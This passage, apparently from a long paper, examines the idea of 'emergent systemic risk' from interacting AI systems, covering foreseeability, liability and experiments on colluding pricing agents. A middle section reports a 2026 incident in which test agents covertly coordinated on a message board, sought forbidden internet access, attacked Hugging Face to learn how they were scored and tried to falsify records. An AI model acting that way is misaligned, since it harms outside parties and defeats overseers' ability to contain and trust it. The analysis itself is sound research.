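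Defining emergence by a lasting gap in explanation also picks out the wrong harms. Ronald and Sipper count neural-network classifiers as emergent because nobody can fully explain their behaviour from their connections. That may be right at the level of neurons, but at the level of the city hall the scanner is one component, and it failed on its own. Bank runs are the opposite case. They arise from depositors reacting to one another, but economists have had simple models of them since the 1980s, so the gap has largely closed.

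In *A Turing test for emergence*, Boschetti and Gray classify emergence based on control instead of surprise. In "pattern formation", an observer finds a pattern useful for describing the system, as with gliders in the Game of Life. In "intrinsic emergence", the system's own parts use the pattern, as traders do when they respond to a market price. In "causal emergence", people can control the whole without dealing with its parts. For instance, someone can ask a friend to play music without knowing anything about the friend's cells.

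The pricing agents show intrinsic emergence, because each one responds to prices that they jointly produce. They would show it no matter how familiar the effect became, so this classification meets Ferris's first requirement. Boschetti and Gray's further claim that no computer program can produce causal emergence is much more doubtful, but the rest of the classification does not depend on it.

### Five claims behind one word

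Someone who calls a harm emergent may be making any of five claims.

| Claim | What it concerns | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody expected the harm | Knowledge | A wide search that finds no earlier prediction |
| The responsible party did not expect it | Knowledge | That party's records and testimony |
| Nobody could have foreseen it with reasonable effort | Knowledge | What people knew at the time, and what it would have cost to learn more |
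| Only simulation can derive it from the parts | How the system relates to its parts | Failed attempts to find a short cut or, ideally, a proof that none exists |
| Nobody can derive it from the parts, even in principle | How the system relates to its parts | Nothing that anyone has found for software |

An old memo can disprove the three claims about knowledge, and they may be true of one company and false of another. The truth of the two claims about the system does not depend on what anyone knows.

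A harm can be foreseeable even if predicting it takes a simulation. Fish and colleagues ran two GPT-4 agents for 300 periods and found that they kept prices high, and a supervisor could repeat that experiment before allowing such agents into a market. A harm that could only be predicted by simulating every trader in the world would not be foreseeable with any reasonable effort. Whether a harm is "reasonably foreseeable" under the AI Act therefore depends partly on the price of computing, but whether it counts as emergent should not.

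The sociologist Robert Merton examined why people fail to anticipate harm in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). The necessary knowledge may not exist or may take too long to acquire. People may wrongly assume that what worked before will work again. They may also want an immediate result too much to consider what else will follow, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Only the first of these reasons suggests that a harm was unforeseeable. Merton also warned against equating unforeseen consequences with undesirable ones, much as Ferris did in 2017.

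### Four kinds of harm

Whether a harm arises from interaction and whether people anticipate it are separate questions, so there are four combinations.

| | Anticipated | Unanticipated |
|---|---|---|
| **Emergent** | Bank runs | The 2010 Flash Crash |
| **Not emergent** | Known misuse of a model | A hidden bug in a single model |

Bank runs arise from interaction among depositors, and they are widely anticipated. The United States has insured bank deposits since the 1930s largely to prevent them. Anticipation can also cause a run. Merton's 1948 essay on self-fulfilling prophecies describes a sound bank that fails because its customers come to believe it will. If emergence required surprise, a run that everyone expected would not count as emergent, even though that shared expectation drives it.

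**A hidden bug** can surprise everybody without involving any interaction between systems. Suppose a lender's model treats a blank income field as an income of zero and rejects thousands of good applicants for a year before anyone notices. A tester could reproduce the error by giving a single copy of the model one form with a blank field. An engineer might trace the bug to two pieces of code that work badly together, which would make it emergent at the level of the code. The analyst therefore has to choose a level before using the table.

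**Known misuse** includes the attack on the hospitals. Developers test models for hacking ability before release because they expect people to misuse it.

**The Flash Crash** is harder to classify. On 6 May 2010, major US share indices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. In *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced much of the fall to one large seller. The seller's automated program was selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume.

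The program sold without regard to price. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume without bringing in new buyers. If this raised trading from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, the program would increase its sales from 900 a minute to 4,500. It sold all 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of similar size by the same firm had taken more than five hours.

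The crash belongs in the emergent row because its speed came from the program and the other traders responding to one another. Prosecutors later charged a London trader with placing large orders he intended to cancel, but that kind of manipulation works only if other traders react to it.

Whether the crash was unanticipated depends on how much detail a prediction must contain. Eight years earlier, Danielsson and Shin had described how selling under a rule can trigger more selling under the same rule. But the seller presumably did not expect to help set off a crash that afternoon, and regulators needed nearly five months to explain it. In June, before the investigation ended, the Securities and Exchange Commission approved automatic trading pauses for individual shares whose prices move too far too fast. A crash with the same mechanism would be better anticipated today, but it would still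 be just as emergent.

### What engineers have learned from accidents

Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) concerns only harms that are both emergent and unanticipated. Perrow defines a "system accident" as one in which several failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated, and argues that such accidents are inevitable in systems that are complex and tightly coupled. Coupling is tight when one event follows another too quickly for people to intervene. His definition of a system accident suits a study of why operators at a nuclear plant become confused. It is less useful for classifying harms, because an accident would no longer qualify once operators learned to expect it.

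Nancy Leveson separates emergent harms from unanticipated ones more clearly. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as an emergent property of a whole system and argues that accidents can occur even when no component fails. One of her examples is the probable cause of the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999. The landing legs produced a brief signal when they unfolded, as engineers knew they might. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still above the surface. Leveson's method of hazard analysis is designed to find such interactions before an accident happens, which would make little sense if emergent hazards were by definition unexpected.

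Jeffrey Mogul's *Emergent (Mis)behavior vs. Complex Software Systems* (2006) proposes a catalogue of emergent misbehaviour. It includes machines that synchronise when they should act at different times, systems that swing between extremes, and programs that wait for one another forever. Engineers have seen all of these many times, and the catalogue helps them recognise the next instance. If emergence were defined by surprise, they would have to delete each entry as soon as they had learned it.

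### Tests and where they fail

A tester can start by examining each part alone. If one copy of the lender's model makes the error by itself, the tester does not need interaction to explain it. Finding no error is less informative, because an agent may behave differently in situations that only other agents create, as in the naming game. Adding up the results of separate tests can also mislead, because the risk that the 100 lenders fail together does not show in a test of any one lender, even though it requires no interaction.

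Testers can distinguish harm caused by interaction from harm caused by common exposure by cutting the links between the parts, for instance by showing pricing agents only recorded prices. A version of this test happened by accident during the Flash Crash, when an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the futures contract for five seconds. Prices steadied and began to recover soon after trading resumed. But the pause also gave people time to think and new buyers time to arrive, so it changed more than the links. In a live system, testers can rarely change one thing at a time, and agents may find another way to communicate.

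A third test is to imagine that everyone had known about the harm in advance and ask whether "emergent" would still apply. It would for the pricing agents, but not for the bug in the lender's model, where the only reason to use the word was that no one had anticipated the harm. The test can expose a confusion between "emergent" and "unanticipated", but it cannot show how a real system works. It also requires the analyst to imagine that people knew about the harm and did nothing, when people often prevent harms they know about.

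The best evidence of whether people anticipated a harm is what they wrote down beforehand, because memory is unreliable here. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out judge that outcome to have been more likely than people who do not know. Ronald and colleagues suggest that researchers document their expectations before they diagnose emergence.

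Records don't always show what a developer expected. A safety team that lists 200 possible failures a year will probably have listed the one that happens, even if nobody on the team expected it. A company that fears lawsuits may write down less than it knows. The most useful records give a probability for each failure and describe it precisely enough for someone else to judge whether it occurred.

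### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had meant to keep the agents in these tests isolated from one another. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

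Part of this behaviour appeared in single agents. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in May tried and failed to get internet access, which it needed to complete a task, without encouragement from any other agent. OpenAI also found that some models had learned to cheat during training, and that their tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. Testing single agents would therefore have revealed a danger, though its size would have depended heavily on the set-up.

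The agents also had a common exposure, because one internal model drove most of the activity and many agents were stuck on the same kind of task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Hundreds of agents therefore had a similar reason to cheat before they communicated with each other.

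Common exposure could explain hundreds of separate attempts to cheat, but not the way the agents worked together. They divided the work, assigned tasks and shared what they found. METR judged that the group reached several milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents accepted that they would probably fail their own task so that others could learn from the attempt. Of 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

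OpenAI cut the links between the agents once, though not as an experiment. In early July it rebuilt a damaged service, which erased the first message board. It restarted the tests on 7 July, the agents had a new board by 8 July, and the main attack began on 11 July. The new board suggests that the agents were strongly inclined to communicate, but it is little evidence of what they would have done if they had stayed apart. The rebuilding also removed other things that the agents had been using.

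Another interruption came around 12 July, when many runs ended, including those of all the central coordinators METR had identified. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. METR attributes the fall partly to the missing agents and partly to the attack producing nothing useful about the scoring.

A proper test would compare agents with and without a message board, on tasks they could and could not solve. METR could not run this test on the main model, which OpenAI had also withdrawn from its own researchers. The evidence still supports calling the collective part of the attack emergent, meaning that it arose from interaction. It does not show that only a simulation could have predicted the attack, because nobody has shown that simpler reasoning would have failed.

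### Who expected it

Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that an OpenAI spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented" on 24 July. An unprecedented event can still be expected, so what particular people knew at particular times is better evidence of whether it was anticipated.

| Who | When | What they noticed or expected |
|---|---|---|
| An internal OpenAI team | Late May | Saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access |
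| OpenAI's on-call staff | 27 June | Learned that agents in a test were using a message board, and advised that stopping the test was not required |
| Leaders of OpenAI's incident response | 5 July | Were not aware of the board or what it meant |
| Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators | Before the investigation | Assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, or that one had created several helpers |

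The first three rows come from OpenAI's own account. Some employees had seen the agents communicating weeks before the attack, but others who had to decide how to respond had not heard about it, so "OpenAI did not expect it" is too simple. In its technical report, OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also describes the incident as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events".

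In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she had been very wrong about: the number of agents, how much they communicated, their aims, their willingness to make sacrifices for one another, and their efforts to falsify records of their actions. An expert's surprise is evidence that the details were hard to foresee. But Cotra had only the few facts that OpenAI had published, not its internal records from May and June.

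People had long predicted that capable agents would deceive and cooperate in pursuit of unimportant goals. One reader, who recommended METR's findings in a comment on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* posted on the forum LessWrong, had expected that much. The reader had not expected that agents would recruit others to sacrifice their own tasks, or that it would happen in 2026.

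California, which sued in November, takes the opposite view from OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks, and says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

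The earlier signs are the strongest part of this argument. The 80 incidents are weaker evidence unless the state can show how many came before July, since later ones could not have served as warnings. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* also points out that these are cases OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court had ruled on any of the allegations when the state filed its complaint.

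OpenAI's public replies do little to support a claim that the attack was unforeseeable. In *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, a spokesperson told CBS News that the lawsuit singled the company out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". OpenAI could anticipate a challenge that every major lab had identified, though its complaint about being the only defendant may be fair. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI also called the attack a "warning shot", which would make the next one even easier to foresee.

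An intrusion by agents that had escaped from a test was probably foreseeable, but a joint attack by 700 of them was much less so. Foreseeability doesn't affect whether the attack was emergent. Even if California won its argument about foreseeability, the agents would still have achieved together what they probably could not have achieved alone.

### Foreseeability and liability

The legal scholar Ryan Calo made emergence one of three distinctive qualities of robots in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015). He uses the word for useful behaviour that people cannot fully predict. Under negligence law, people are generally liable only for harm they could reasonably have foreseen, so Calo worries that some victims of robots will have nobody to hold responsible.

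In a later article, Calo imagines a hybrid car that learns to save fuel by starting the day with a full battery. One night it runs its engine in a closed garage to charge the battery, and the fumes kill the people in the house. Like the hidden bug, this harm is unanticipated but does not arise between systems, since only one car is involved. Calo's problem is therefore about surprise, and it would not arise with pricing agents whose effects everyone knows.

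Jack Balkin replied in *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015) that the law should treat a technology according to how people use it and what relationships result, because technologies have no essential qualities that settle the question. Applied to the car, this argument shifts attention from its unpredictability to the company that chose to sell a car that can change its own behaviour.

Courts also do not usually require a defendant to have foreseen exactly how a harm came about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held that the explosion was unforeseeable, but the boy won because burns from a lamp were foreseeable. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer might be liable for the fumes if it should have foreseen that a car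 could run its engine at the wrong time.

This answers many of Calo's cases, but it makes the result depend on how broadly a court describes the harm. A harm is always foreseeable if the court describes it as "someone got hurt," but almost never if the court describes it as "700 agents formed a team." California avoids some of this difficulty because it is suing for unfair business practices and public nuisance, not negligence, though it still uses foreseeability to argue that OpenAI knowingly endangered the public.

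### Surprise as evidence

Surprise can be evidence that a harm is emergent, but it is not part of the definition of emergence. The strength of this evidence depends on what the surprised person already knew about the parts.

Suppose 20 out of every 100 harms arise from interaction between components and 80 from a single component. An investigator who knows little about the components is surprised by 16 of the 20 and 24 of the 80. Of these 40 surprising harms, 16 arise from interaction, so surprise raises the probability of interaction from 20% to 40%, but a single component is still the more likely cause.

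A second investigator has tested every component alone and is surprised by only 4 of the 80 single-component harms. If this investigator is also surprised by 16 of the 20 harms caused by interaction, then interaction accounts for 80% of the surprises (16 of 20). This is why Ronald and colleagues were right to require an observer who knows the design.

Surprise also becomes weaker evidence of emergence as investigators gain experience. Those who have seen many groups of pricing agents might be surprised by only 2 of the 20 harms that arise from interaction, so they would miss the other 18 if they used surprise as the criterion. While surprise is still informative, a tester can make the most of it by running each agent alone, writing down what the group should do if the agents do not affect one another, and only then connecting them.

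## Whether the combined concept adds anything

"Emergent" can usefully describe a harm that arises from interaction, and "systemic" a harm to a whole system, but a concept that combines them may be unnecessary. For example, "left-handed dentist" picks out a group that neither word picks out alone, yet hardly any useful generalisations apply specifically to left-handed dentists.

### Carnap's criteria

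In the 1940s the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a method for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one, which he called "explication". Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, divides the method into two steps: clarifying which use of the old word is at issue, for instance by listing clear cases, and then stating rules for using the new concept. Carnap's standard example is "fish". The everyday word once covered whales, which caused no problems in the fish trade. Biologists replaced it with a concept that Carnap called *piscis*, roughly a cold-blooded aquatic animal with a backbone, which excludes whales.

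The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* lists Carnap's four criteria for a good replacement:

- Similarity: people can use the new concept in place of the old one where it matters, though some cases may move, as whales did.
- Exactness: the rules for using it are clearer than before.
- Fruitfulness: it supports many generalisations.
- Simplicity: it is no more complicated than the other criteria require.

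All four are matters of degree, and one vague concept can have several good replacements. Carnap, for example, distinguished between evidence that makes a theory probable and evidence that only makes it more probable than before. A medical test that raises the chance of a rare disease from 1% to 10% "confirms" the disease only in the second sense. Carl Hempel had shown that some plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other, and Carnap traced this absurd result to mixing the two meanings.

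Peter Strawson objected that anyone who replaces a concept has changed the subject instead of solving the problem. Carnap answered that many philosophical problems exist only because ordinary words are imprecise. That answer is less help in law, because a court applying the AI Act has to use the Act's meaning of "systemic risk" even if a clearer one is available. A new concept can therefore guide researchers and legislators, but it cannot change developers' existing legal obligations.

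### Is "emergent" redundant?

One argument against the combined phrase has two premises:

1. Systemic risks arise from interaction.
2. Whatever arises from interaction is emergent.

Every systemic risk is then emergent, and the word "emergent" adds nothing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) comes close to this position. It attributes systemic risks to interactions between AI systems and society rather than to individual AI failures, and it lists emergence among the properties of complex systems that produce these risks.

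Some systemic risks arise from common exposure rather than interaction. The 100 lenders with the same flawed model would all lose money even if nothing connected them, and Hacker and colleagues count failures of one widely adopted model as systemic. The attack on the hospitals doesn't arise from interaction either, but it qualifies as systemic in the AI Act's capability-based sense because of a single model's abilities.

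The premise that systemic risks arise from interaction is false if "interaction" means that the parts of the system affect one another. If the word means anything broader, almost every harm from AI satisfies the premise. The lenders' losses could be said to involve interaction because the lenders act on the model's scores and borrowers then default, but in that sense a chatbot that tells one patient to take the wrong dose also causes harm through interaction with society. People can decide to reserve "systemic" for risks that arise from interaction, but they should then drop "emergent" as redundant, and they will need another term for risks like the lenders' losses.

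If "emergent" means only "arising from interaction", then whatever arises from interaction is emergent by definition. This is not true in Bedau's sense, because the outcome of some feedback can be calculated without a simulation, as with the one-line formula for a falling market. Someone who calls a systemic risk emergent in Bedau's sense is therefore giving a supervisor useful information, namely that only a simulation will reveal the risk.

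"Systemic" is not redundant either, since a few agents that overcharge for kettles cause an emergent harm without endangering any larger system. Some risks are therefore both emergent and systemic, but neither word implies the other. The same is true of "left-handed" and "dentist", yet "left-handed dentist" is not a useful category. To be useful, the combined concept also needs to support generalisations that don't follow from "emergent" or "systemic" alone.

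The combined concept is useful in at least one way, because it identifies harms that someone who can observe the whole system has to prevent. If a harm is emergent but small, the victims can seek compensation afterwards. If it is large but comes from one model, a regulator can make the developer test that model before release. If it is both large and dependent on interaction, compensation may come too late or the firms that owe it may be ruined, and no single firm's tests will reveal the danger. There are exceptions, because one company sometimes runs every part of the system, as OpenAI did in the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

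### Does the phrase only label ignorance?

Critics can also object that people call a harm emergent when they cannot explain it, and that calling it emergent does not explain it either. Worse, saying that a harm "emerged" suggests that nobody caused it, which helps those responsible avoid blame.

The complaint about explanation is fair to much of how people use "emergent", but it does not apply to a definition that comes with a test. If a tester runs pricing agents together and separately and finds that prices rise only when the agents can respond to each other, the tester can call the rise "emergent" and be reporting the result of an experiment.

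The complaint about responsibility is harder to answer. In a comment on the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah points out that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX "accidents" and still blame Boeing. To Shah, "structural" suggests much more strongly than "accident" that no particular person or organisation was at fault. "Emergent" can also give that impression.

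In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) imagines a regulator that imposes strict rules on AI systems used for decisions such as hiring. Firms respond by splitting each system into a filter, a recommender, a human review and a final check, so that every component falls below the threshold for the rules. The discrimination continues, and Paz concludes that "no individual decision caused the failure". Yet in the scenario, somebody at each firm decided to split the system to reduce the firm's exposure to the law.

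Looking beyond the last person in the chain can also identify more people who are responsible. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) discuss the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018 in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later established that the car had detected the victim in time, but that engineers had switched off the emergency brake because a very sensitive brake might make the car look worse than its competitors. The engineers also felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. This account adds the people who put the engineers under pressure to those responsible, without clearing the engineers.

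Guidance can allocate duties for interaction in the same way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) does so under its principle of "multi-agent stability". Developers set rules for how agents delegate work and share context, and work out how errors could spread. Deployers test for behaviour that emerges when agents interact, even if each agent has passed its own evaluation. These roles are easiest to fill when one organisation deploys all the agents. The guidance is less clear about who would test rival sellers in a market together, because they have no common deployer.

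### Does the concept change what people do?

The best argument for the concept starts from the fact that a system can be unsafe even though each part is safe alone. When this happens, people have to change what they test, how they add up risks, and whom they expect to prevent the harm. A concept that picks out such cases would therefore be fruitful in Carnap's sense.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents with fixed sets of capabilities may together reach a forbidden capability that neither could ever reach alone. The smallest example needs only three capabilities, one of which depends on both of the others. For instance, if one hospital agent can read patients' records but cannot send messages outside the hospital, and another can send messages but cannot read records, they can leak a record only by working together.

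*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a similar result but plays down its significance, on the grounds that a system of agents is "just a *bigger* agent" and whatever holds for the safety of one agent also applies to the group. This argument is mathematically correct and suits an organisation that runs all the agents. It is little help in a market, because nobody deploys the whole system, has access to all of it or can switch it off.

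A proof that an effect can occur does not show how often it does. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026) looked for the effect in credit decisions. Four copies of one model played a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. They judged 5,760 invented loan applications one after another, and the last agent made the decision. The experimenters tried all 24 orders of the same agents. With a model of 3 billion parameters, the approval rate ranged from 67% to more than 95% depending on the order. With a model of 70 billion, it varied by 14 percentage points. Elsewhere the paper gives wider ranges, of 59 and more than 21 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

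Bajaj and colleagues conclude that safety depends on how agents are connected and not on the size of the model, but in some of their own results both mattered. When the four agents voted separately and a judge combined their votes, the small model approved 95% of applicants with poor credit and all other applicants. The large model approved 75% of those with poor credit and 90% of those with good credit, so it still distinguished between them.

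They also found that large models agreed with one another in more than 99.9% of cases when they judged in sequence, compared with about 90% for small models, and they interpret this as deference to the model that answered first. But four copies of one model might agree almost as often without seeing each other's answers. The agreement would then come from common exposure, and the remedy would be to change the mix of models rather than the order in which they answer.

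Interaction can also add more risk than the agents pose separately. Suppose that 100 agents share a network and that each has a 0.01% chance per year of causing a serious failure by itself. The separate risks add up to about 1%. But 100 agents form 4,950 pairs, and if interaction within each pair adds 0.001%, a tenth of the risk from one agent, the pairs contribute almost another 5%. An assessor who added up only the single-agent results would miss most of the risk.

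As for prevention, Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, cites evidence that in German markets with two competing petrol stations, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. A regulator examining stations one at a time could have approved the first station's software and missed the effect of the second station adopting it too. Lee also reports an experiment in which instructing language-model agents not to collude did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that agents built on GPT-5-mini did respond to such instructions, so they may work for some models.

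A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that safety engineers don't need the term "emergent systemic risk", because they already test whole systems. For example, they can use Leveson's hazard analysis to look for dangerous interactions between parts that each work properly. This objection to the term is largely right, since its useful idea is that harm can depend on interaction, and engineers had that idea long before language models existed.

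The reply is weaker for systems that nobody designed. A safety engineer usually works for someone who operates a plant, a spacecraft or a hospital and can pay for the analysis. No one commissioned the combination of agents in a market, so no one has to analyse it unless a rule requires it. Such a rule has to describe the harms it covers, and legislators will need a defined term for them, whichever words they choose.

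### What follows from emergence and what does not

Two papers argue that governments should regulate AI as a complex system. Many of their recommendations would be sensible even if AI systems never interacted.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, mostly use "emergence" for abilities that appear suddenly in a single model. Their examples include GPT-3's ability to learn a new task from a few demonstrations and the jump from 2% to over 25% on the FrontierMath benchmark with OpenAI's o3 model. They treat feedback, cascades and connections between systems as separate features of complexity. They recommend that regulators act early and at scale, adapt their rules as conditions change, and, when a risk could spread quickly, intervene before the evidence is complete.

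The case for early action depends on how fast harm grows. Kolt and colleagues compare AI to a pandemic, in which the harm from delay multiplies while the burden of early measures tends to grow in proportion. If the number of people harmed doubles every week, a regulator who waits four weeks faces 16 times as many victims. In a pandemic this growth comes from contact between people, but the figure would be the same for a faulty model whose customers doubled every week and never affected one another.

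Kolt and colleagues also say that the AI Act's definition of systemic risk largely ignores cascades. They are right that the definition does not require or describe cascades, but they quote only the part about foreseeable negative effects and leave out the condition that a risk can spread at scale along the value chain.

Paz separates complexity from scale more carefully. A system with many parts can still be predictable, and on Paz's account a system is complex because its parts adapt to one another. Paz advises regulators to map those interactions, simulate a rule before adopting it, and treat every rule as provisional.

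The white paper offers no data, and its one scenario requires less complexity than Paz assumes. Suppose a regulator objects when one group's pass rate is below 80% of another's. A firm splits its hiring system into four stages, and at each stage women pass at 90% of the rate for men. Each stage is acceptable on its own, but the ratio over all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which is below the regulator's threshold. The problem involves no feedback, and an auditor can find it without a simulation by multiplying the four ratios. The remedy is to audit the whole hiring process rather than each stage separately.

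| Recommendation | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Act early and at scale | Fast growth, and harm that is hard to reverse |
| Revise rules as evidence arrives | Uncertainty, as with any new technology |
| Accept incomplete evidence | Uncertainty combined with fast growth |
| Audit a whole decision process | The way parts combine, even without feedback |
| Consider how connected an AI system is | Interaction |
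| Simulate how firms will react to a rule | Interaction |

Only the last two depend on parts affecting one another. Governments do not need the concept of emergent systemic risk to justify the others.

### A candidate definition

No source gives a definition that combines all the useful elements. The following is a reconstruction from several of them. A risk is an emergent systemic risk from general-purpose AI models if it meets three conditions:

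1. **System harm.** The harm would seriously impair the functioning of a named system, such as a country's electricity supply or its credit market.
2. **Interaction.** The expected harm would be much smaller if the parts stayed the same but could not affect one another.
3. **Model contribution.** General-purpose models make the harm that depends on interaction substantially larger than it would be with a stated alternative.

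The first two conditions adapt the definitions in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*. That study also shows why the analyst has to name the system. A computer virus that disables control devices could affect an electricity network and a gas network differently, because the gas network would still have gas in its pipes.

The third condition has to refer to interaction again. The table gives invented figures, in millions of euros, for the expected yearly loss in two markets.

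| | Market A | Market B |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model agents that can affect one another | 10 | 10 |
| The same agents with their links cut | 2 | 7 |
| Simpler programs that can affect one another | 3 | 5 |
| Simpler programs with their links cut | 2 | 2 |

In both markets the loss falls if someone cuts the links, and it also falls if someone replaces the language models. In market A, interaction costs 8 million with language models and 1 million with simpler programs, so the models add 7 million through interaction. In market B, interaction costs 3 million with either. The language models there simply make worse mistakes, which cost 5 million whether or not the agents are connected. Market B has a problem with its models and a problem with its links, but the models do not make the links more dangerous. If R is the expected loss, the quantity to measure is

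[R(models, linked) − R(models, cut)] − [R(alternative, linked) − R(alternative, cut)].

By Carnap's criteria, the definition is reasonably exact once the analyst has chosen the system, the alternative and the size of loss that counts as serious. It is similar to how many researchers use the phrase, though it excludes the shared-model case, which some would include. It is fruitful because researchers can use it to decide which experiments to run. It is weakest on simplicity, because applying it means comparing four situations, and in a working market nobody can observe more than one of them at a time.

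### Swapping the model

The definition still has to explain how a harm can come "from" a model when the harm, such as a high market price, is a property of a whole system and not of any one model. "From" can describe a cause, as when a traffic jam comes from cars although no car is a traffic jam. A single model can have a tendency that produces the harm only when the model interacts with others. Testers can look for this tendency by replacing the model, keeping everything else the same and measuring whether the risk changes.

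Lee's experiment applies this test to the interaction case. Four sellers competed for 200 periods in a simulated market, with identical instructions and no communication. Lee tested four models, running the market 20 times with each model playing all four sellers. Each model was its developer's cheapest, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. The competitive price was 1.33 and a monopolist would have charged 2.05.

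| Model behind all four sellers | Average price | Excess over competitive price | Share of the possible extra profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 44% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 13% | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | 97% | −15% |

The last column runs from 0% for competitive profits to 100% for a monopolist's. Replacing Claude with DeepSeek cut the overcharge by more than two-thirds, so the choice of model contributed to the harm. The result for GPT-5 nano shows why the tester must first decide what the harm is. Its agents drifted to prices so high that customers left, and the sellers earned less than they would have under competition. Measured by profit, the swap from Claude to GPT-5 nano ended the collusion, even though the remaining customers paid more than before.

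The effect of a swap also depends on the other agents. When Gemini replaced two of the four DeepSeek agents, the sellers' share of the possible extra profit rose from 24% to 73%. When it replaced two of the four Claude agents, the share rose only from 79% to 92%, a difference that may be partly due to chance. Gemini therefore has no fixed share of the harm for a court to assign.

Gemini always opened at 3.00, the highest starting price of the four models on average, and tended to keep prices high in mixed markets. Claude and DeepSeek agents then priced slightly below it and earned more. A court that penalised whoever had raised the price would also be penalising a seller that gained less than its rivals.

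Finally, the answer depends on what replaces the model. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, replacing a model with one of a different size lowered the overcharge by only one percentage point, to 21%. When a simpler learning program replaced one of the agents, the overcharge fell to between 2% and 8%. A tester should therefore try another general-purpose model, to learn whether this particular model matters, which is relevant to its developer. The tester should also try a simpler program or a person, to learn whether general-purpose models matter as a class, which is what the definition requires. Swapping one general-purpose model for another wouldn't show this if they all caused the same harm, because the harm would remain after the swap.

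### Three rival concepts

Other researchers have proposed concepts for harms that do not come from one faulty or misused AI system. If one of these concepts already covers the same harms, the combined concept is unnecessary.

**Structural risk** is the oldest of the three. Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced it because analysts sorted AI risks into accidents and misuse, and so looked only at the last step before the harm. They ask how technology changes the situation in which people act. For example, AI might help a state track an enemy's hidden nuclear missiles. The enemy, fearing it could lose them, might then strike first in a crisis, even if no AI system failed and nobody misused one. They assume that in many such situations the risk would stay much the same if one agent behaved differently.

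Structural risk is broader than emergent systemic risk in most respects. It requires neither general-purpose models nor several AI systems, and it includes the pressures that lead companies to neglect safety. Its boundary is hard to draw because nearly every harm has some structural cause. The online post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* acknowledges that a category for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries.

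The pricing agents fit it only partly. In Lee's market, a seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the others charged the monopoly price would raise its own profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per period and reduce each rival's to 0.08. One seller can upset the arrangement, so changing one agent can change the risk. Claude and Gemini agents also seldom retaliated, answering a new undercut with a cut of their own only about one time in five after the first 30 periods. The structure of the market still matters, because all four sellers earn more at high prices as long as nobody undercuts.

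Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a sudden catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine, from **accumulative risk**, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event causes the permanent collapse of civilisation. In the paper's scenario for 2040, AI has spread manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, unemployment and violations of rights. A cyberattack then cuts power on three continents, markets crash and people riot. Domestic crises and failing infrastructure prevent governments from coordinating a global response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

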